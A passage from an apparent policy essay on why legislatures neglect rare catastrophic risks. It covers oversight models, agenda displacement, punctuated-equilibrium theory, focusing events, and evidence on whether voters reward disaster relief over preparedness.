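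On this view, detailed legislation like the showerhead bill is often a sign of distrust. Republican and Democratic administrations had repeatedly reversed each other's definition of a showerhead, and an act of Congress would make it much harder for the next administration to change it again. The definition matters little for public safety, but the same distrust could lead Congress to write technical limits on reactors or laboratories into statute, where they would be slow to update as the science changed.

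Once legislators have delegated the detail, they need a way to find out whether the agency is doing its job. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In "police patrol" oversight, a committee looks for problems by examining a sample of an agency's work. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups ways to complain, and acts when they do.

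McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers alarms to patrols. Patrols take up members' time, and much of what they find wouldn't bother any voter. With alarms, other people do the searching, and the member who fixes the problem gets the credit. They thought critics who said Congress neglected oversight had overlooked most of the oversight it did.

An alarm works only if somebody suffers a harm, notices it and can connect it to the agency. If an agency that handles 100,000 benefit claims a year doubles its error rate from 1% to 2%, another thousand people have a reason to complain, and some will write to their representatives.

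If an agency is supposed to keep the chance of some disaster at 1% a year, but does its job so badly that the chance doubles to 2%, the probability of six years without a disaster falls only from about 94% (0.99⁶) to about 89% (0.98⁶). Complaints come only after the disaster has happened. A committee that started out thinking the agency equally likely to be doing well or badly, then heard no complaints for six years, should therefore raise its estimate that the agency is doing well only from 50% to about 52%. The lack of complaints is almost no evidence that the agency is doing its job.

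Parliamentary questions may have a similar weakness. In *Do Different Parties Respond to Different Problems?*, Bevan, Borghetto and Seeberg (2024) matched oral questions in ten European parliaments with indicators for the economy, immigration and terrorism, and found that the indicators generally influenced what members asked about. Members get regular unemployment figures, but no comparable series for the chance of nuclear war.

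Legislatures can partly fix this by requiring people to report near misses. This helps with reactors and laboratories, where small failures are fairly common and can resemble the early stages of a large one. It works much less well for nuclear war, because governments have often kept near misses secret for decades. For threats like that, a committee that wants to find problems has to look for them itself, through inspections, exercises and regular hearings. That takes the time and expertise that relying on others to raise the alarm was supposed to save.

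### What a detailed safety rule does

Building codes specify how a roof must be tied to the walls, and high-containment laboratories must keep air flowing inwards so that pathogens don't escape. The US Atomic Energy Commission's 1970s rule on emergency cooling for nuclear reactors shows why such precision matters.

A common type of reactor holds its uranium fuel in thin tubes of zirconium alloy, with water flowing past to carry away the heat. If a large pipe breaks, the water escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so emergency pumps have to refill the reactor before the tubes fail. The rule required a company to calculate what would happen in such an accident and to show that its design would stay within these limits:

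- No tube gets hotter than 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).
- Oxidation consumes no more than 17% of a tube's thickness at any point.
- The reaction between metal and steam produces no more than 1% of the hydrogen that it would if all the metal around the fuel reacted.
- The core keeps a shape that water can still cool, and the cooling continues for as long as the fuel needs it.

Each limit relates to a way the accident could get worse. Hot zirconium reacts with steam and releases heat, which speeds up the reaction and can eventually make it self-sustaining. Oxidised tubes turn brittle and may shatter when cold water hits them. The reaction also produces hydrogen, which can explode, as it did at Fukushima in 2011. An interim standard had allowed 2,300°F, so even a small change in the temperature limit was a decision about safety margins.

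A law that only told companies to keep reactors cool would give an inspector very little to check. A numerical limit lets the regulator reject a design before anyone builds it. It's hard to know how many accidents the rule has prevented, and the rule covers only the failures its drafters imagined. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the emergency pumps started as intended, but the operators misread the situation and cut the flow, and part of the core melted.

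Congress left all of these limits to the commission. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 called for "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and the commission decided what that meant in degrees and percentages. So a country can have very detailed safety law without its legislators spending much time on the detail. They still have to fund the regulator and check its work, but this makes different demands on their time than drafting the rules would.

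### Where one matter excludes another

The displacement claim has serious support. In *Agenda Setting in a Problem-Solving Legislature*, Adler and Wilkerson (2013) say that attention to compulsory issues displaces other business because agenda space is scarce. Their finding that the compulsory share grows as bills advance is consistent with this. It shows which bills get priority, but not that the others would have passed if Congress had had more time. Whether compulsory work displaces other bills probably depends on which kind of time is scarce.

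Most bills that reach the House floor take a quick route. In 2015–16, 78% of the bills and joint resolutions that got there came up under "suspension of the rules", according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Legislation Is Brought to the House Floor*. This procedure limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority, so leaders use it for measures with broad support. Another 5% came up by unanimous consent, and only 18% needed a special resolution from the Rules Committee, as the showerhead bill did. In the Senate, modest bills often pass by unanimous consent or as part of larger must-pass legislation, senators and staff told researchers at the Niskanen Center, a think tank.

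Total floor time isn't fixed either. The Wilson Center's *Comparative Legislative Data for the House of Representatives* lists House hours ranging from 1,694 to 2,445 for five Congresses between 1993 and 2002. More hours don't necessarily produce more laws. The Congress that sat longest, in 1995–96, enacted the fewest laws over its full two-year term, 333, while the 1999–2000 Congress sat for 266 fewer hours and enacted 580.

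Floor time is scarce mainly for contested bills. If even one senator objects to a bill, leaders may need days of procedure to reach a final vote. A widely supported bill on asteroid detection could therefore pass alongside many bills naming post offices, but a disputed bill on nuclear weapons would have to compete for floor time with tax bills, immigration bills and the confirmation of nominees.

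Committee time is probably a tighter limit for complicated subjects. Minor bills often skip the committee stage. In the same five Congresses, 27% to 43% of the measures the House passed had no formal committee report. A preparedness law can't safely skip this stage, because someone has to hear from hospitals, drug companies and state officials, then negotiate the text. Energy and Commerce has to do that work in addition to its work on appliances and other subjects.

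Staff time may be the tightest limit, because expertise doesn't transfer easily. An aide who knows energy efficiency can't fill in for a month for one who knows vaccine procurement. This suggests that pandemic preparedness loses staff time mostly to other health issues, such as insurance premiums and drug prices, and hardly at all to showerhead rules. Attention to one subject may also increase attention to a related one, since a hearing on hospital capacity can lead to one on pandemics. *Clustered Policy Attention and Punctuated Equilibrium* (DeGolia, 2014) considers both crowding out and spillover in Congress's work on energy and environmental policy.

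Taking up one matter necessarily rules out another only where the rules fix the number of slots. In Italy's weekly question time, each party group can ask one question for immediate reply, so a group that asks about inflation can't also ask about pandemics in that session. Members can submit as many written questions as they like, so a question on one subject doesn't prevent a question on another.

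### COVID-19 and attention to climate change

COVID-19 is the best natural test of whether one issue displaces another, because it arrived suddenly and independently of the climate debate. It greatly reduced news coverage of climate change. *The coronavirus crisis as tipping point* cites a global monitoring project that found climate reporting fell 59% between January and April 2020. In Australia, climate change fell to less than 1% of media content in March and April.

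Attention to climate change seems to have dropped only briefly during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Hijacking or helping?* counted statements in the German and Swiss climate debates during 2020. Statements only about climate change fell to 125 in April, the year's lowest figure, while another 79 used COVID-19 as an argument for or against climate action. Climate-only statements had risen to 344 by June, and the debates were back at pre-pandemic levels by July. *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?* (2026) describes the same decline and recovery in its review of earlier work.

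That review also distinguishes attention from worry, and reports much stronger evidence that people have a limited supply of attention than of worry. Studies of worry in Britain have produced conflicting results. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* compared survey answers from April 2019 and June 2020 and found no significant change on three of four measures of how serious people thought climate change was. On the fourth, the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Beiser-Mcgrath, in *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern*, used other UK panel data and concluded that concern had fallen.

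The evidence from parliaments is weaker. *Mapping the Political Discourse in the Brazilian Chamber of Deputies* (2026) used a statistical model to sort speeches from 2003 to 2025 into themes, and found that health was the dominant theme from 2020 to 2023. This shows that the pandemic occupied a large part of the debate for years. It doesn't show which subjects received less attention as a result, and a topic that was never dominant could have shrunk or grown without affecting the finding.

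*Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026) classified speeches in 28 European parliaments and found that health, the economy and government operations got a lot of attention in most of them. It also found that agendas were less diverse in parliaments dominated by core functions such as the economy and government operations. But the comparison pools 2017 to 2022, so it mixes pre-pandemic and pandemic years.

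Shares can also mislead. Health's share of written questions in the Italian parliament roughly doubled from late 2019, which reduced the combined share of all other topics. But members can ask unlimited written questions, so they might still have asked as many about climate as before. Parliaments also met less. Lex-Atlas: Covid-19, a project comparing countries' legal responses to the pandemic, found that parliaments stayed open in 14 of 23 parliamentary systems, 8 of 12 presidential ones and 6 of 10 semi-presidential ones. If a parliament had closed, a fall in its number of climate debates would be little evidence of its priorities.

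Some committees kept working on climate during the pandemic. In late November 2020, the UK's Environmental Audit Committee was about to hold its final evidence session on greening the recovery from COVID-19, and a week later MPs launched an inquiry into hydrogen's role in reaching net zero, according to the UK Parliament website. These committees had climate in their remit and members who had chosen to work on it, which may have kept it on their agendas while the chamber and the press were occupied with the virus.

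None of these studies measures how much of a parliament's time went to climate change just before and just after the pandemic began, so the size of any displacement there is unknown. The case is also an imperfect test of whether detailed lawmaking displaces work on catastrophes, because the pandemic was itself a catastrophe. It pushed climate change out of the news in spring 2020 and probably displaced a good deal of routine legislation too.

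## How do rare threats reach the agenda?

COVID-19 took over many parliaments' agendas within months, although experts had warned of a pandemic for years. *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* (True, Jones and Baumgartner, 2006) describes a similar pattern across politics, which is mostly stable and changes in small steps but occasionally departs a long way from the past. Political scientists call this pattern punctuated equilibrium. It suggests that a threat gets little attention until something pushes it over a threshold and then gets a lot, rather than gaining attention steadily as the evidence builds up.

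### A model of delayed response

Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, explain the pattern by starting from an ideal decision-maker who follows every available indicator of how the world is going, such as disease counts, crime figures and intelligence reports. The decision-maker weights each indicator by its relevance and reliability and adds them up:

L = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₖIₖ + error

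Each I is an indicator, each w is its weight, and policy moves up or down with the weighted total, L. Individual indicators may vary widely, but the sum of many independent ones tends towards a normal distribution, or bell curve. Most policy changes would therefore be small or moderate, and very large ones would almost never happen.

Politicians can't follow everything, so they tend to focus on one indicator and neglect the others. US policymakers, for example, had plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq but treated it as irrelevant until photographs of prisoner abuse came out. Jones and Baumgartner simulated this effect with five very irregular indicators and measured the results by kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and rises when more of the changes are either tiny or extreme. The sum of the indicators had a kurtosis of 2.94 when all five were weighted equally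 and 5.65 when one had 80% of the weight.

Institutional friction, meaning the rules and costs that hold up a response until pressure passes a threshold, exaggerates the pattern. Jones and Baumgartner compare three equations for the response R to a signal of strength S:

- R = βS, where there is no friction and the response is proportional to the signal.
- R = βS − C, where acting has a fixed cost C, so weak signals get no response.
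- R = βS × C, where C depends on the signal. It holds back the response to a weak signal but amplifies the response to a strong one, because politicians who would normally resist may join the bandwagon.

They approximate the last case with R = βS³. If β is 1, quadrupling the signal from 0.5 to 2 multiplies the response by 64, from 0.125 to 8.

In a further version, which they built with James Stimson, S includes any unanswered part of earlier signals, and C is now a threshold. If S is above C, the response is βS. Otherwise it is λβS, where λ is between 0 and 1.

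Suppose that warnings about poor security at laboratories holding dangerous pathogens get a little stronger each year. The threshold is 3, β is 1, and λ is 0, so a signal below the threshold gets no response at all:

| Year | New signal | Unanswered from before | Total | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 0 |
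| 5 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The warnings in year 5 are only slightly stronger than those in year 4, but the response goes from nothing to 4.0. A legislature without friction would have done the same amount in total, spread over the five years. The delay matters a great deal for prevention, because an accident in year 4 would have happened before the legislature had done anything.

Small responses can also postpone the large one. If λ were 0.4, the legislature would do a little each year, and the accumulated pressure would still be below the threshold in year 5, at about 2.3. Pressure can also fall without any action, because in the model a signal in the opposite direction, such as a year of good news, cancels some of what has built up.

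### Evidence from budgets and laws

If this account is right, policy changes should include a very large number of tiny ones and many more extreme ones than a bell curve would produce ("fat tails"). Jones and Baumgartner found this pattern in US budget figures for 1947 to 2003. Their simulation with memory produced a similar pattern, but real budgets had a sharper peak and fatter tails. They attribute the difference mainly to what the simulation left out, including cascades, in which politicians copy one another.

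In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (2009), Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues extended the test to 32 sets of records from the US, Denmark and Belgium. They expected the tails to get fatter at later stages of policymaking, because a member can ask a question alone but a budget needs agreement among many people. They compared the process to an earthquake, in which friction holds two plates in place until accumulated stress makes them slip. The size of the slip depends much more on that stress than on the final push.

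The scores below use L-kurtosis, a version that single extreme values affect less. A bell curve scores about 0.123.

| Stage | US | Denmark | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 0.22–0.30 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Hearings or parliamentary questions | 0.27–0.33 | 0.27–0.35 | 0.23–0.30 |
| Laws (in Denmark, bills and government reports) | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Budgets | 0.48–0.54 | 0.43–0.49 | 0.64 |

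All 32 sets had fatter tails than a bell curve, and budgets stood out in every country. The earlier stages fit the prediction less well. US laws scored about the same as presidential elections and lower than hearings, although passing a law is much harder than holding a hearing. News coverage had fat tails even though editors can easily change subject, so Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that friction is only part of the explanation.

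Fat tails can also arise without any threshold. Desmarais (2019), in *Punctuated Equilibrium or Incrementalism in Policymaking*, found that the variability of inputs such as public opinion changes from period to period. If a government always responded in exact proportion to events, but half its years were calm and the other half were three times as turbulent, pooling all the years would give a kurtosis of about 4.9, compared with 3 for a bell curve. Fat tails in any single set of records are therefore weaker evidence of a threshold. This problem affects the contrast between US laws (0.25) and US budgets broken down by programme (0.48) less, because the two sets of records cover nearly the same years and therefore much the same events.

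Baumgartner and colleagues also found that increases were more extreme than decreases. Governments take up new subjects faster than they drop old ones, so a brief surge of attention to a rare threat could create a lasting programme. But the shape of the distribution can't show which subjects get the surges, or whether those subjects are the most dangerous.

### Problems that someone counts

*The policy agenda effects of problem indicators* (Kristensen, Mortensen and colleagues, 2022) examines what draws politicians' attention. It compares 17 indicators, including unemployment, crime, road accidents and carbon dioxide emissions, with the share of parliamentary questions on each subject, by country and year. The data cover more than 220,000 questions from Australia and six European countries between 1960 and 2015.

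Members asked more about a problem when it was severe, when it was getting worse, and when their country was doing worse than the others. Improvement had no detectable effect. A rise of one percentage point in unemployment was associated with an increase of 0.04 percentage points in the share of questions about unemployment. That is small, but the average subject received only 1.88% of questions.

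This looks more like a steady response than a sudden one, but the statistical model was linear, so it wasn't designed to find a threshold. Asking a question also takes little effort, and legislators who ask about a problem every year may still put off passing a law or a budget to address it.

Rare threats are at a disadvantage because politicians need a number to respond to. An interviewee told the political scientist John Kingdon that "it helps for a problem to be countable". Kristensen and colleagues could study only subjects with a suitable indicator over many years, so they left out disease prevention, which no single figure represents and which would probably include most work on pandemics. None of their 17 indicators tracks the chance of a catastrophe, although carbon dioxide emissions are related to one. Surveys provide a count of asteroids, but there is no similar figure for nuclear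 war.

Changes in an indicator had a detectable effect only for some problems, such as those that people notice in everyday life or that affect many people. A small rise in the probability of an engineered pandemic would affect everyone, but nobody would notice it in everyday life.

### When the news goes into storm mode

Threats without an indicator can still reach politicians through the news. *The non-linear effect of information on political attention* (Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues, 2017) tested whether sudden bursts of coverage have an extra effect on Congress by comparing 31,034 front-page stories in the *New York Times* with 15,435 congressional hearings from 1996 to 2006.

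One study defined a media storm as coverage of a topic that grows to at least two and a half times the previous week's level, fills at least a fifth of the front page, and lasts at least a week. It found 61 storms on domestic matters, including storms about the Columbine school shooting and Hurricane Katrina.

Without a media storm, when a topic's share of the front page rose by one percentage point, its share of hearings rose by 0.26 points. With one storm in the previous three months, the rise in hearings was 0.39 points, and with two it was 0.52. So each additional story mattered more during a storm, as the threshold model predicts.

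The extra effect is smaller than those figures suggest, because the estimates also subtract 2.4 points for each storm. If two topics have the same amount of coverage over three months, the one with a storm gets more hearings only when that coverage exceeds about 18% of the front page. The average topic had about 3%, so only the very largest stories get more hearings as storms than their coverage alone would bring.

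Walgrave and colleagues don't attribute all of this to newspapers, since coverage partly reflects real events and hearings also generate news. A storm doesn't always mean that much is at stake. Their examples include the collapse of the energy company Enron, which affected the national economy, and the court battle over whether to remove one woman's feeding tube. The researchers excluded defence and international affairs, so the results offer little evidence of how Congress would respond to a burst of news about nuclear weapons.

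### What disasters do to the agenda

Many media storms begin with a focusing event, political scientists' term for a sudden, visible disaster that draws political attention to a problem. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* describes such events as rare and harmful, and explains that they can expose policy failures, mobilise people and make change possible for a time. Thomas Birkland (1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. Interest groups then try to widen or contain the debate, depending on what they stand to gain.

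A disaster's effect on the agenda varies with the type of disaster and with who is already working on the problem. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled more than 10 million gallons of oil off Alaska, and the public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island had less concrete results. Its effects were harder to see, and nuclear power already divided politicians sharply.

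A disaster could change the law by getting a stalled bill onto the agenda, or by persuading members who would otherwise have voted against it. Voting records from the US House show a much larger effect on the agenda than on members' positions. Between 1973 and 2002, the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, identified the pro-environment side in 380 important House votes. Fifteen of these votes came after one of five disasters and concerned that disaster: the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the chemical leak at Bhopal in India, and the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State.

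Congress paid attention. Three Mile Island came up in hearings 52 times in the 1979–81 term, but only three times in the 1987–89 term. Yet members were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the pro-environment side on the fifteen disaster bills than on other environmental bills in the same year.

The most likely reason is that the bills were more ambitious. Sponsors of disaster bills had taken the pro-environment side in 73% of their votes, compared with 57% for sponsors of other environmental bills. For votes up to 1998, accounting for the sponsor's record shrinks the gap from 3.3 points to 0.7, which is too small to distinguish from zero. So disasters seem to have encouraged committed environmentalists to propose more ambitious bills, without making the average member more willing to support them.

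Support also varied widely around the average. It was 15 points higher than usual on bills about Love Canal and 27 points lower on bills about Chernobyl. The House voted on raising the nuclear industry's accident liability in 1975, before either nuclear disaster, and again in 1987, after both. Of the roughly 130 members who voted both times, 25 switched from supporting higher liability to opposing it, and only five switched the other way. Campaign money may also have mattered, since members who took no corporate contributions were more likely than usual to support the disaster bills, and support fell as the corporate share of contributions rose.

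Some of these disasters still led to major laws. After the Exxon Valdez spill, the House passed an oil-spill liability bill by 375 to 5. Love Canal led to Superfund, which had spent about $30 billion cleaning up hazardous waste sites by 2000. A disaster can therefore change the law without winning over many opponents, provided that it leads to a vote on a bill that enough members already support.

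### When a disaster gets in the way of prevention

A severe disaster may also use up the money and political effort that prevention needs. *Defocusing disasters?* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) models this for climate change. In the model, a disaster makes voters more worried about future disasters, which increases demand for action to limit climate change. But the disaster also destroys wealth and creates rebuilding costs, which makes that action harder to afford.

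In a simplified version, a disaster increases mitigation only if

βακθψ > γδK

The left side represents the effect of alarm. It grows with political patience (β), the effectiveness of mitigation (α), the link between climate risk and disasters (κ), voters' tendency to overreact to vivid events (θ) and how much a disaster raises future risk (ψ). The right side represents the strain on resources. It grows with the severity of the damage (δ), the capital exposed to it (K) and how quickly extra consumption loses its value to voters (γ).

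More severe damage increases only the right side, so a bad enough disaster reduces mitigation. This result follows partly from the model's assumption that a worse disaster doesn't make voters more convinced that climate risk has risen, though in reality it might.

Galanis and colleagues illustrate the model with a series of windstorms that hit western Europe in early 1990. Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands each had far more disasters that year than their own average, and the researchers compared them with twelve other countries. In surveys from a smaller group of countries, concern about global warming rose most where the damage was greatest relative to the economy. Over the following decade, however, the four countries averaged 0.3 fewer mitigation laws than the others, and they passed none until 1997.

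This is weak evidence that the storms delayed climate law. A difference of 0.3 laws is about one law for every three countries, and only four countries were in the affected group. Finland qualified for that group with just two disasters in 1990 because it normally had almost none. Several countries in the comparison group, including Germany, France and the UK, were also in the storms' path. Galanis and colleagues call the case an illustration, not a definitive causal test.

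Most of the other research reviewed finds that disasters do little to strengthen or weaken preventive policy. One study found no significant link between climate disasters and mitigation policy. Another found that after extreme weather, mainstream European parties paid no more attention to the environment than before, and Green parties paid more only briefly.

The contrast with the Exxon Valdez may be due to the different remedies. Oil-spill law dealt directly with the cause of the spill and made identifiable companies pay. Cutting one country's emissions does little to protect it from the next windstorm, so its politicians have a reason to spend on flood defences and repairs first.

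### Threats without a precedent

A threat that has never occurred may produce no signal, and it gives nobody a reason to complain about the agency that is supposed to prevent it. In the laboratory example, pressure built up because each year brought new evidence of a problem. Years without new evidence add no pressure, so the legislature gets no closer to the threshold, however large the expected loss is.

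Experts can warn politicians about rare threats, but politicians have to decide how much weight to give the warnings. Interest groups, think tanks and government agencies already send Congress more information than it can use. Someone who forecasts unemployment builds up a record that others can check every month, but someone who puts the chance of an engineered pandemic at 0.1% a year can't build up such a record in a lifetime. Even a legislature that weighed all its information carefully would therefore struggle to decide how much to rely on the pandemic estimate.

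Legislators can't wait for a focusing event to put human extinction on the agenda, because nobody would be left to learn from it. A nuclear war that left survivors would give them a strong reason to prevent another, but it might also destroy the tax base and institutions they would need to do so. This is the resource problem in the model by Galanis and colleagues, on a far larger scale than a windstorm could cause.

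Politicians can sometimes learn from smaller events. An outbreak that kills thousands, for example, can expose weaknesses that would matter in one that kills millions. But politicians may prepare only for a repeat of the same event, or decide that it couldn't happen to them. After Chernobyl, the US nuclear regulator concluded that American reactor designs already adequately addressed the accident's causes. Even if the regulator was right, its conclusion shows how a disaster abroad can leave domestic rules mostly unchanged.

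Findings about storms and spills may not carry over to threats such as asteroids, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons, which could be easier or harder to get onto the agenda. Oil and nuclear companies had money at stake and could organise against new rules, while almost nobody profits from leaving asteroids undetected. Astronomers could also discover an asteroid on course to hit the Earth years in advance, which would give legislators a vivid and credible warning before any harm occurred. People with strong scientific, commercial or military interests would oppose rules on engineered pathogens or nuclear weapons, and legislators might get no such warning of the danger.

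Baumgartner and colleagues argue that the threshold for attention falls for subjects related to one that already has politicians' attention, as happened with policies connected to the "war on terror", and rises for unrelated subjects during a war or an economic crisis. The period after a natural pandemic may therefore be a good time to propose safeguards against engineered pandemics, but a bad time to ask for money to prevent a nuclear war.

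## Do elections discourage prevention?

A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 3.9% chance of happening during a four-year term (1 − 0.99⁴). A politician who pays for protection against it takes the blame for the cost immediately, but has only that small chance of seeing the protection work before the next election. Over three terms, the chance rises to about 11%. A politician who does nothing has a 96% chance of finishing a single term before the disaster happens, so neglect carries little political risk.

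Smaller disasters give voters many more chances to judge a national government. If 50 places each have a 1% yearly chance of a severe flood, and the floods are independent, there is an 87% chance of at least one during a four-year term. Presidents therefore deal with floods fairly often, and researchers can compare how people voted afterwards in places that got different amounts of help. They can't do this for nuclear war, so nearly all the evidence on voters and prevention comes from ordinary disasters.

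### What American voters rewarded

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares federal disaster spending with votes in US counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It sorts federal programmes into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control, firefighter training and earthquake contingency plans. It adds up the spending and the damage from natural disasters in each county over the three years before each election.

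In 2008 prices, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year between 1985 and 2004, while the federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness. Relief spending per person rose from $5.00 before the 1988 election to $68.18 before the 2004 election. Preparedness spending per person fell from $1.41 to $0.53, or rose to $3.55 if one includes a new programme of firefighting grants, most of which were related to terrorism.

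Counties that get a lot of relief may also differ in how they usually vote, so Healy and Malhotra used a regression to compare each county with itself at other elections. The regression also removed swings that affected the whole country and accounted for each county's damage and its previous vote for the president's party.

When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the county's vote, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and too small to distinguish from zero.

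Healy and Malhotra then tested several possible reasons. Voters didn't reward even projects that started and finished within one term, so the reason doesn't seem to be that they credit the wrong president for projects that take many years. Short memory doesn't seem to explain it either, because spending in the year before the election had about the same effect as spending over three years. Voters also didn't respond to very large projects, which should have been easier to notice.

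Relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, but not when it paid for collective purposes such as clearing debris. This fits the earlier point about credit claiming, that politicians gain most from benefits with an identifiable recipient. It may also explain much of the result for preparedness, because only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals. That was too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness spending if they received the money directly.

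One reason for caution is that counties that had voted more heavily for the president's party got more relief, even after accounting for damage. The regression controls for the previous vote, but if the White House also sent money to places where it was gaining support, some of the apparent electoral reward for relief would be due to growing support attracting money.

### How a dollar of preparedness becomes $15

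The same paper is the source of a widely repeated estimate that a dollar of preparedness avoids about $15 of damage. To get it, Healy and Malhotra ran another regression to see whether counties that had received more preparedness money suffered less damage afterwards. The calculation goes as follows:

1. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles went with a 0.105% fall in damage in the next cycle.
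2. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so the fall was worth about $49.4 million.
3. Preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so the 1% increase cost $6.7 million.
4. Dividing the saving by the cost gives $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar within a single cycle.
5. A levee goes on working after that, but it wears out, and a saving in the future is worth less than one today. Healy and Malhotra assumed 4% annual interest and 6% annual depreciation. This shrinks the saving by about a third per cycle, starting with the first, so the series runs roughly $5.00, $3.40, $2.30 and so on. It adds up to about $15.

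The estimate is imprecise, because the standard error on the 0.105% figure implies a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27. It is also an average over past projects. Healy and Malhotra point out that governments probably fund the most urgent projects first, so the next project would do somewhat less good than the average. But avoiding even $3 of damage for each dollar spent would be a good return.

If each dollar spent on preparedness really returned $15, spending an extra $1 per person before the 2000 election would have cost $291 million and produced a net gain of about $4 billion. The government would still have spent more than ten times as much on relief as on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra conclude that voters "seem interested only in the cure", and that politicians who want re-election respond accordingly.

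### A reason to distrust prevention

Voters could behave this way without being short-sighted. *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann 2023) summarises a formal model of this that the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty published in 2019. In the model, voters see what a politician spends on prevention, whether a disaster happens, and what the politician then spends on relief. They don't know how likely the disaster was or whether the politician is corrupt. A corrupt politician can profit from prevention projects even when nobody needs them.

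Suppose that 50 out of 200 politicians are corrupt and always order flood defences because they make money from the contracts. The other 150 are honest and order them only when the risk justifies it, which is half the time. Of the 125 politicians who order defences, 50 are corrupt. A voter who sees a politician order defences should therefore raise the estimated chance of corruption from 25% to 40%, and can conclude that a politician who orders none is honest.

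Relief doesn't create the same suspicion of corruption, because everyone can see the flood. An honest politician who knows the flood defences are necessary may therefore leave them unbuilt to avoid looking corrupt. Voters would need a believable estimate of the risk from somebody who doesn't profit from the contracts. Telling them more about the spending wouldn't help, since they can already see it.

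Hartmann tested a related idea in southern Malawi, where severe floods happen almost every year and people have little reason to doubt that they need protection. Respondents chose between two imaginary candidates for parliament in each of six rounds. Hartmann randomly varied whether each candidate had worked on preparedness or relief, and whether the work had succeeded.

Respondents rewarded relief efforts more than preparedness efforts. But when they learned that the preparedness had reduced the damage, they valued it about as much as effective relief. They also became more willing to reward preparedness after several rounds in which it worked. So they seem to have wanted protection but doubted that a politician's efforts would provide it. Hartmann found no evidence that corruption explained this doubt, so the experiment supports the general idea that voters are wary better than it supports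 Gailmard and Patty's explanation of why they are.

### What Americans say they want

Healy and Malhotra used election results to infer what voters valued. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, asked people directly and got a very different answer. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, weighting the samples to resemble the population.

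After reading a definition of each kind of spending, 69% of the 2021 respondents said the government should prioritise prevention over relief, and 20% said the opposite. Most Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also preferred prevention. Support for spending more was weaker in these groups, at close to half.

People often approve of sensible-sounding things in surveys, so Gilens and colleagues tested support for prevention in several ways. They told respondents that more spending might mean higher taxes. They also showed people ten reasons for putting relief first, which lowered average support for prioritising prevention from 0.80 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. Arguments for prevention lowered support for prioritising relief from 0.61 to 0.55. When asked about disaster spending before the survey had mentioned prevention, 30% of respondents brought up prevention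 in their own words, and 33% brought up relief.

In the test most relevant to politicians, respondents considered an imaginary governor running for re-election. In some versions, the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for more prevention or more relief. In others, the governor had refused to do so. Spending on prevention increased the share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, while spending on relief increased it by 1.5 points.

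Gilens and colleagues also found 11 statewide referendums between 1990 and 2022 that a legislature had put to voters in a general election and that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of all referendums that legislatures put to voters in general elections over a similar period. Eleven cases are too few to show that prevention is unusually popular, and legislatures choose when to hold these votes, sometimes just after a disaster. Still, the results make it hard to believe that most voters dislike paying for prevention. The measures they approved included $800 million for flood mitigation in Texas and $400 million for dams and flood control in New Jersey.

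In an earlier survey, *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino stress that this is significantly less than half, and treat the survey as a study of why people oppose long-term investment. Gilens and colleagues interpret the same number as support for it. Their interpretation seems better for judging actual budgets, because federal agencies spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, so preparedness got around 3% of the total.

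Bechtel and Mannino asked respondents about a dam that would cost $2 million and prevent about $20 million of damage each time a river flooded, which it did once every ten years. More than 30% opposed the dam or were indifferent.

Personal experience of disasters made no consistent difference to either answer, whether the researchers measured it by people's own accounts or by records of damage where they lived. But respondents who read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave about $5 million more to preparedness than the average of $44 million among the others.

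### How voters can approve and still not reward

The surveys and the election results are consistent because voters can approve of a policy without rewarding a politician for it. To reward prevention, voters have to know who funded it and care enough to let it outweigh party loyalty, the economy and everything else in the campaign. Survey experiments and referendums show voters who funded it and give them little else to weigh.

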